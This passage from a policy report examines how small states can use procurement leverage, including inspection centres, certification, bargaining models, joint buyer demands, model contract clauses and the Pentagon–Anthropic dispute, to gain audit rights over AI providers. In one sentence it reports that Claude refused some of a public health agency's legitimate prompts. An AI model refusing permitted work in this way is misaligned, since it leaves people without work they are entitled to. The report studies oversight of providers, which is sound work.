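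| Microsoft | Governments and international organisations that Microsoft accepts | Selected source code for products such as Windows and Office | Read and search the code; the 2003 terms forbade changing, recompiling or disclosing it |
| Kaspersky | Regulators, government experts and corporate customers, though it may refuse a request | Source code, updates and the rules for detecting threats | Read the code and rebuild it to compare with the public version |

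Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003) reported that Microsoft's original terms banned recompiling, so visitors could not use HCSEC's method to check that the code they were reading matched the Windows they had bought. Kaspersky does allow this check, according to Security MEA's *Kaspersky expands its network of Transparency Centers*. Similarly, an inspector who may look at an AI model but not run the provider's own matching procedure has to take the provider's word for which model they are inspecting.

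Small states can join these programmes, but it is hard to tell how many have. Microsoft originally identified more than 60 eligible countries, partly on the basis of their intellectual property laws. Microsoft's *Government Security Program* puts current membership at over 40 countries and international organisations, and the company lets each government decide whether to disclose its participation. Kaspersky has a centre in Kigali, but that does not show that Rwandan officials have inspected anything. Namibia's communications regulator took Kaspersky's training in assessing software, which may have been more useful than a visit because officials can apply the skill to other suppliers.

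#### Finding faults or reassuring buyers

Kaspersky counted 60 reviews of its products in the first five years, about one a month across all its centres. Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative* does not describe what those reviews found, but it does give results for the company's bug bounty scheme, which pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. Researchers reported 59 minor vulnerabilities over the same period and earned about $82,000. Microsoft says its code-reading website can be used to look for vulnerabilities, but has published no comparable figures for what governments found.

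The visits probably did more to reassure buyers than to find faults. Microsoft's original programme offered visits of one or two weeks, whereas HCSEC had dozens of full-time specialists who spent years developing their own tools. Governments may have found flaws and reported them privately, and a supplier may write better code if it knows outsiders will read it. But a ministry should not treat the existence of a viewing centre as evidence that anyone has inspected the code thoroughly.

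Kaspersky's centres did not persuade the US government either. The company had opened one in Woburn, Massachusetts, but visitors to a centre can inspect only the current code, not future updates. In June 2024 the US Department of Commerce prohibited Kaspersky's antivirus software after considering the company's proposals to reduce the risk. Covington's *Commerce Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024) explains that antivirus software has full access to a computer, and that American officials feared Kaspersky's employees could use this access to help the Russian government. The officials concluded that none of the proposed measures would solve the technical problem.

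### Certification and exclusion

A state that can't run its own centre can rely on shared certification. GSMA, the mobile industry's association, runs a scheme in which auditors examine how a supplier develops its products, and accredited laboratories test the equipment against common security requirements. A regulator in a small country can ask for the results without employing its own testers.

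The drawback is that a certificate covers a particular version. If a supplier heavily modifies its products for each operator, as Huawei did in Britain, the certified base station may differ considerably from the one installed, so the operator still has to check that they match. A certificate for an AI tutor would likewise lapse when the provider changed the model, and it would have to cover the national language.

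Several small states kept suppliers out of their networks instead. In 2018 New Zealand's signals intelligence agency blocked an operator's plan to use Huawei in its 5G network. Estonia passed a law in 2020 that made operators seek approval for their network technology, and in 2021 Lithuania restricted suppliers it considered unreliable. These measures required far fewer specialists than inspection at Banbury did. No inspection could remove the fear that a foreign government might one day order a supplier to misuse its access, but these measures addressed it.

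The British parliamentary committee argued in 2013 that excluding Chinese companies would probably not provide the protection its supporters expected, because Western suppliers also made or bought components in China. This objection is strong if the danger is a faulty or doctored component, but weaker if the danger is a hostile update, because then which company controls the updates matters more than where the components are made.

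Excluding an AI provider is easier than removing base stations, though a ministry would have to retrain staff and rebuild some software. However, excluding one provider may not remove the risk. A government that feared another American export order would gain nothing by replacing Anthropic with OpenAI. It would need to use a provider outside American control or run a model on its own computers.

### Why suppliers opened their doors

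Huawei's reputation in Britain mattered beyond its British sales because it wanted to prove to other governments, especially the American one, that they could trust its equipment. The parliamentary committee concluded that Britain had successfully used this concern about reputation. Microsoft and Kaspersky also had foreign governments to win over. Losing most small governments' fees would hardly affect OpenAI and Anthropic, but a prominent customer's opinion could still matter to them. OpenAI promotes its work in Estonian schools to other education ministries, so a bad public report from Estonia might cost it more than the Estonian contract is worth.

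The buyers also had alternatives, since operators could buy from Ericsson or Nokia and governments could install Linux. A ministry that wants a tutoring chatbot has a similar choice, but a cybersecurity agency that wanted Mythos in April 2026 had no such alternative.

Frontier AI differs from telecom equipment most in the state's legal power. A 1984 law let British ministers restrict operators to approved products and require access to source code. Officials were reluctant to use it against Huawei because of the likely trade, financial and diplomatic consequences, and the government would have had to compensate BT. The government relied on persuasion and an agreement instead. Even so, Huawei was negotiating with a state that could give orders to Huawei's customers, who had its equipment in their buildings.

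A small state can give similar orders to its own schools and hospitals, but it usually has no power over a provider's computers abroad. EU members have some indirect power through the European Commission, but Rwanda has none.

Even with all these advantages, Britain waited until March 2012, about seven years after BT signed its contract, for Huawei to begin releasing both its product code and the underlying platform code. An AI provider may retire a model little more than a year after releasing it, so a government that wants deep access would have to agree on the inspectors, their clearances and the matching procedure before it knew which model they would inspect.

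## What gives a buyer leverage, and what joint demands have achieved

British operators could pressure Huawei because they could buy base stations from Ericsson or Nokia instead. Economists call the alternative a party has if negotiations fail its outside option. A government's leverage over an AI provider depends on both sides' outside options, so a small country with a good alternative may do better than a large one without one.

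### Who loses more if talks fail

Suppose a tutoring contract on standard terms would give an education ministry $5 million in value after subtracting the price, and give the provider $1.5 million in profit. A rival's tutor would give the ministry $4 million in value, also after its price. If talks fail, the ministry loses $1 million and the provider loses $1.5 million.

In John Nash's 1950 bargaining model, each side gains half the value a deal adds beyond what they would have without it. Here the deal adds $2.5 million, so each side should gain $1.25 million. On standard terms the ministry gains only $1 million, so it can expect a concession worth another $250,000, such as notice of model changes. If the rival's tutor is bad at the national language and worth only $1 million, the deal adds $5.5 million and each side should gain $2.75 million. The ministry would then gain $4 million on standard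 terms, so the provider could raise the price by $1.25 million and still expect the ministry to sign.

Later models, which build on Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 work, are less encouraging. In these models, an outside option affects the outcome only if the party would actually take it. A ministry that values the standard contract at $5 million and the rival's at $4 million will not leave over a missing clause, and a provider that knows this can ignore the threat. The outcome then depends on which side loses less by waiting.

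A law can make the ministry's threat to walk away believable. If a statute forbids the ministry to sign any contract that doesn't require notice of model changes, the provider must either add the clause or lose $1.5 million. The EU's rules for banks work this way. For a small state, the danger is that every provider might refuse, leaving its schools without an AI tutor.

### What a small state can offer

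Money is usually the weakest source of leverage. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026, or about $11 million an hour. Apolitical puts the budget for the pilot year of Estonia's school programme at €4 million, which is probably under $5 million. At that rate, the two companies took in as much in less than half an hour. OpenAI can have received only part of Estonia's budget, since the programme also had other costs.

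Prestige may be worth more to the provider. The first country to put a company's tutor into every school gives it an example to show other education ministries, but the twentieth adds little. A country that starts late might still be first at something else, such as a national assistant for nurses. The provider gets most of this value when the minister and a company executive announce the deal, so the ministry should settle the clauses on logs and model changes before it agrees to a launch date.

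Data can also be valuable if the provider cannot easily get similar data elsewhere, as Israel and Iceland found with Pfizer. Waiting does a ministry little harm if no school depends on the product yet, and a better or cheaper model may appear in the meantime. But if a minister has promised parents a tutor by September, the provider can exploit that deadline.

Competition between providers helps a buyer even when none of them offers an audit right, because their standard terms differ. Anthropic has the firmer deadline for reporting data breaches, and OpenAI promises longer notice before it retires API models. A ministry could ask each company to match the other's better term. Neither could easily call the request unworkable, since its competitor already offers that term to ordinary customers.

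All this leverage shrinks once a country depends on one product. A ministry can keep some of it by writing software that works with more than one provider's model and by running its national test set on a competitor's model every few months.

#### Why donated licences weaken a demand

A provider that gives licences away loses no fees if the government leaves. It may lose publicity, future sales and a generation of pupils used to its product, but these losses are uncertain and mostly far off. Free licences also weaken the government's position, because the benefits of switching to a paid rival have to be worth at least the rival's full price. The ministry may struggle to justify to the finance minister spending €2 million on a similar tutor with better incident reports.

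A gift may also bypass the tender in which a government would normally set its conditions. A country could apply its buying rules to gifts, or pay for the part it most needs to control. For example, it might accept free accounts for teachers but buy API access for the pupils' AI tutor so it could keep the logs itself.

Providers that donate licences want something in return, usually the use of the government's name and access to its schools. A ministry can therefore ask for a lot before it accepts. It has much less to bargain with in the second year, when the provider can let the free licences expire.

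### A worked example of a joint demand

The figures in this example are illustrative. One small government brings a provider $1.5 million in profit and asks for an audit that would cost the provider $500,000. If the provider considered only this customer, it would agree and keep $1 million.

But 200 other customers might hear of the concession. If each has a 10% chance of asking for the same audit, the provider expects 20 more requests, which would cost it $10 million. It would lose $9 million overall by agreeing, so it refuses. If twenty such governments instead ask together and accept one shared audit that costs $3 million, the provider agrees because they bring in $30 million.

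The second case looks better than it should because it leaves out the other customers, who might also hear about the shared audit. The table adds this cost and varies some of the other assumptions.

| Case | Profit at stake | Expected cost to the provider | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer; nobody else asks | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | Agrees |
| One buyer; 200 others each have a 10% chance of asking | $1.5 million | $10.5 million | Refuses |
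| One buyer; 200 others each have a 0.5% chance | $1.5 million | $1 million | Agrees |
| Twenty buyers; one shared audit | $30 million | $3 million | Agrees |
| Twenty buyers; shared audit and $10 million of further requests | $30 million | $13 million | Agrees |
| The same, after twelve buyers drop out | $12 million | $13 million | Refuses |
| The same with all twenty, but only a 30% chance that they would leave | $9 million | $13 million | Refuses |
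| Twenty buyers with donated licences; one shared audit | None | $3 million | Refuses, unless publicity is worth more |

For a single buyer, the result changes from agreement to refusal once the chance that each other customer will ask for the same terms exceeds 1%, so a provider is more likely to agree if the concession stays secret.

Customers also read the same news and hire the same lawyers, so their requests may come at the same time. If there is a 10% chance that all 200 ask and a 90% chance that none does, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the provider might have to pay $100 million. A cautious company would therefore be more likely to refuse than one that considered only the average cost.

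A coalition's leverage depends on its members' willingness to walk away from a deal. A provider facing twenty governments could offer several of them a research laboratory or free licences if they sign separately. In the example, the coalition can succeed only if it loses no more than eleven members. Members could protect themselves by agreeing in advance that none will sign before a fixed date.

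The most doubtful assumption is that an audit costs the provider only what it spends on the audit. A provider may worry more about leaked secrets, or about a finding that loses it sales elsewhere. If it expects a bad finding to cost $30 million, it will not agree to an audit to win the twenty governments' business. Governments can reduce the other costs by paying for the audit, as the standard data audit clauses require customers to do. A $3 million audit split among twenty governments would cost each $150,000.

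A profit of $1.5 million is probably a high estimate for a country with a programme like Estonia's. Twenty such programmes would have a combined budget of less than $100 million, or under nine hours of the two companies' revenue. The demand could still succeed, because the provider should compare the profit with the cost of the audit, not with its total revenue. But senior staff have limited time, and a request worth a few hours' revenue may never reach anyone who can approve it.

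### Model clauses in the EU and the United States

Public buyers can coordinate without negotiating together if they all put the same clause in their contracts. In the EU, a group of experts supported by the European Commission has published model contractual clauses for buying AI, based on earlier ones from the city of Amsterdam. The clauses, updated in March 2025, come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version requires the supplier to document the system, provide for logging, help explain its results and cooperate with audits.

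They are voluntary, and none of the published agreements between small states and frontier providers contains them. They suit a company that builds a system for a city better than one that sells the same model to millions of customers. A local firm that builds a tutor on OpenAI's API could sign the audit clause in good faith, but it could not let the ministry inspect OpenAI, because its contract with OpenAI gives it no such right.

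The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for federal agencies, tried to make a clause compulsory. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft released on 6 March, would have required officials to insert the clause in every contract for AI covered by the rule. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause covered the origin of AI systems, intellectual property, data use, change management and performance standards. It would also have overridden the seller's commercial terms.

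Suppliers first asked for more time. GSA had planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts in March or April, but postponed it to the next update and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). That day the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, submitted its *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026), which praised the effort to set safeguards. According to the law firm Venable (2026), one term that caught suppliers' attention was an irrevocable, royalty-free licence for the government.

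GSA published a much-revised draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) attributes the revision to "substantial pushback from industry". The new draft lets suppliers leave trade secrets out of their documentation and caps what they owe when the government stops using a system. It also requires the government to give suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending the contract, and it protects data that a supplier already owned.

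The suppliers did not get everything they wanted. The new clause applies only when a language model processes government data, but PilieroMazza, another law firm, calls the remaining duties "far more detailed and enforceable". Suppliers were still objecting in August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

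The clause's title now refers to safeguarding "data within" language models rather than safeguarding AI systems. This brings the clause closer to the providers' own data processing addenda, which contain little about how a model behaves. The trade secrets exception could also let a provider withhold its test results or a tutor's hidden instructions from a buyer by describing them as secret. A small state that copies the clause could instead require the provider to show such documents in confidence to an independent expert.

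If GSA adopts the clause, small states may benefit without having negotiated it. A provider that already notifies American agencies of changes could send the same notices to Estonia for very little extra money, so it could no longer plausibly object to the cost. It might still refuse because it doesn't want a legal duty to a foreign government.

### What suppliers disclose when buyers ask

The GovAI Coalition of American cities, counties and states is the largest coalition of AI buyers with a public record. It began in 2023 and now has more than 600 public bodies as members. Suppliers generally have to complete its AI FactSheet before they can join the coalition or sell to its members. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and known limits.

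Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what the coalition obtained. They collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers separately scored each FactSheet from one to three on several subjects, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, and then settled their disagreements by discussion.

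The suppliers disclosed the most about what their products were for. Of the 39 FactSheets, 16 got the top score on use and limitations, while 22 got the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 gave no performance results. Eighteen of those mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no figure. Others gave a figure without describing the test, such as 90% accuracy in "internal testing". No supplier reported results on a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products. One supplier answered the question about performance by saying how much time its product saved in writing reports, which does not show whether the reports are accurate.

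The interviews suggest several reasons. Suppliers feared that competitors would get their answers through public records laws. Many also treated the FactSheet as an advertisement, since the coalition publishes completed ones in a searchable register. Some could not have answered, because they had built their products on a model such as GPT-4, whose developer had not told them what data it contained.

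Buyers also contributed to the problem. The coalition mainly checked whether suppliers had answered every question and left members to judge the quality of the answers. Both sides told the researchers that public bodies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical information. Many relied on security certificates such as SOC 2 reports because no equivalent existed for a model's behaviour.

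Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an evaluation. One official described a supplier that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to rely on FactSheets alone to certify products, and recommend adding independent audits, trials and a way for governments to share their experiences.

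This is good evidence about voluntary answers to open questions, but weaker evidence about coalitions in general. The suppliers interviewed had at most 200 staff, and a frontier provider has far more test results to share. The coalition also set no penalty for a poor answer. It had enough influence to get suppliers to fill in a form, and might have learned more if members had agreed not to buy from a supplier that left out its test results.

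The wording of the questions also matters, because a provider can answer "How do you measure performance?" with marketing. A group of health ministries could instead send the same 700 medical questions to every bidder's model and record the scores themselves. For anything they can't test, they could ask for a date or a number, such as how many days' notice the provider gave before each of its last five model changes.

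### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had nearly every source of leverage a buyer could want. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, so it had three other suppliers under contract when it fell out with Anthropic.

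The dispute was about usage restrictions, not audits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

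On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's executives that he had "many other vendors to choose from". He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he said he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also mentioned a law that might let the government compel Anthropic to supply the model. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

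Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully punished it for its criticism. The court accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, two to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. The August ruling remained in force.

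The case was still open in November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

The contract was worth little to Anthropic. It would have brought in at most $100 million a year over two years, less than 0.2% of the company's annualised revenue, which Todd puts at around $65 billion by September 2026. But Anthropic told the appeals court that the wider ban might cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and it still did not give way.

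The department also found it hard to stop using Anthropic. It continued to negotiate after announcing the ban, and at one point told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close". On 11 September, more than six months after the President's order, it was still preparing to move the last of its classified work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A health ministry with two programmers may not be able to replace a provider quickly either.

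A small state's modest request for information may succeed where the Pentagon's demand failed. Anthropic considered the two restrictions essential to its purpose as a company, and no provider has publicly said the same of its record of model changes. An earlier episode in the court's order supports this. In 2025 the American public health agency, the CDC, found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and the companies that supplied the model to fix the problem without any threat being made.

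### Whether purchasing can serve as oversight

Critics of purchasing as a form of oversight can argue that what buyers want makes them poor inspectors. A ministry chooses an AI tutor because it hopes pupils will learn more, and the minister who announced it will not be eager to publish evidence that the tutor gives dangerous advice. One city official told Kuehnert and colleagues that officials there did not want "to get technical" about how a system worked, only to know how it solved their problem. That is reasonable for a customer, but an inspector has to examine how the system works.

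A government can deal with this by giving the audit right to someone other than the department that buys the model. The contract could name the national audit office or the data protection authority as an inspector, with its own budget and the power to request records without the minister's approval. This costs the provider nothing extra if the contract limits the total number of inspections.

Lack of staff is harder to fix. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study of records requests to 42 American public agencies, which found that the agencies lacked even basic information about the algorithms they used, such as the data behind them. An audit right would have been little use to an agency that did not know what to ask. Small states can share specialists, as banks do in pooled audits, and hire a university for a particular test, but someone in each government still has to understand the results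 well enough to act on them.

Another objection is that a buyer's logs cover only its own use, so they would not reveal an incident like the Medicare breach. Several countries comparing their logs and complaints would notice faults that looked like isolated accidents in each country, but they would still need a law to cover people and systems outside their contracts.

Purchasers may also keep their findings secret. A provider can offer a discount in return for silence, and a government may accept because it gets the discount while other people bear the risk. The Dutch government published its reports on Microsoft, but another government might not. A parliament could stop ministers from agreeing to silence by requiring publication of every audit summary, with a short delay for security flaws.

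A less familiar objection is that a customer can use its leverage for any purpose. In the Pentagon dispute, the department used its power as a customer to demand fewer restrictions on a model rather than more information about it. Some people will think it was right to do so, since elected governments and not companies should decide how an army fights. But a government could use the same tactics to obtain incident reports or to make a chatbot report on its critics. A regulator can misuse its powers too, but its statute at least limits the purposes for which it may use them.

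The best argument for seeking audit rights through purchasing is that a government can begin at once. Australia expects to introduce its law on incident reports in 2027, more than six months after the Medicare breach, and a smaller country may wait longer for a law that providers take seriously. An education ministry about to renew its tutoring contract can ask for a change log this month. If the provider agrees, officials will also learn what such a log contains and how often it is late, which would help them draft a better law.
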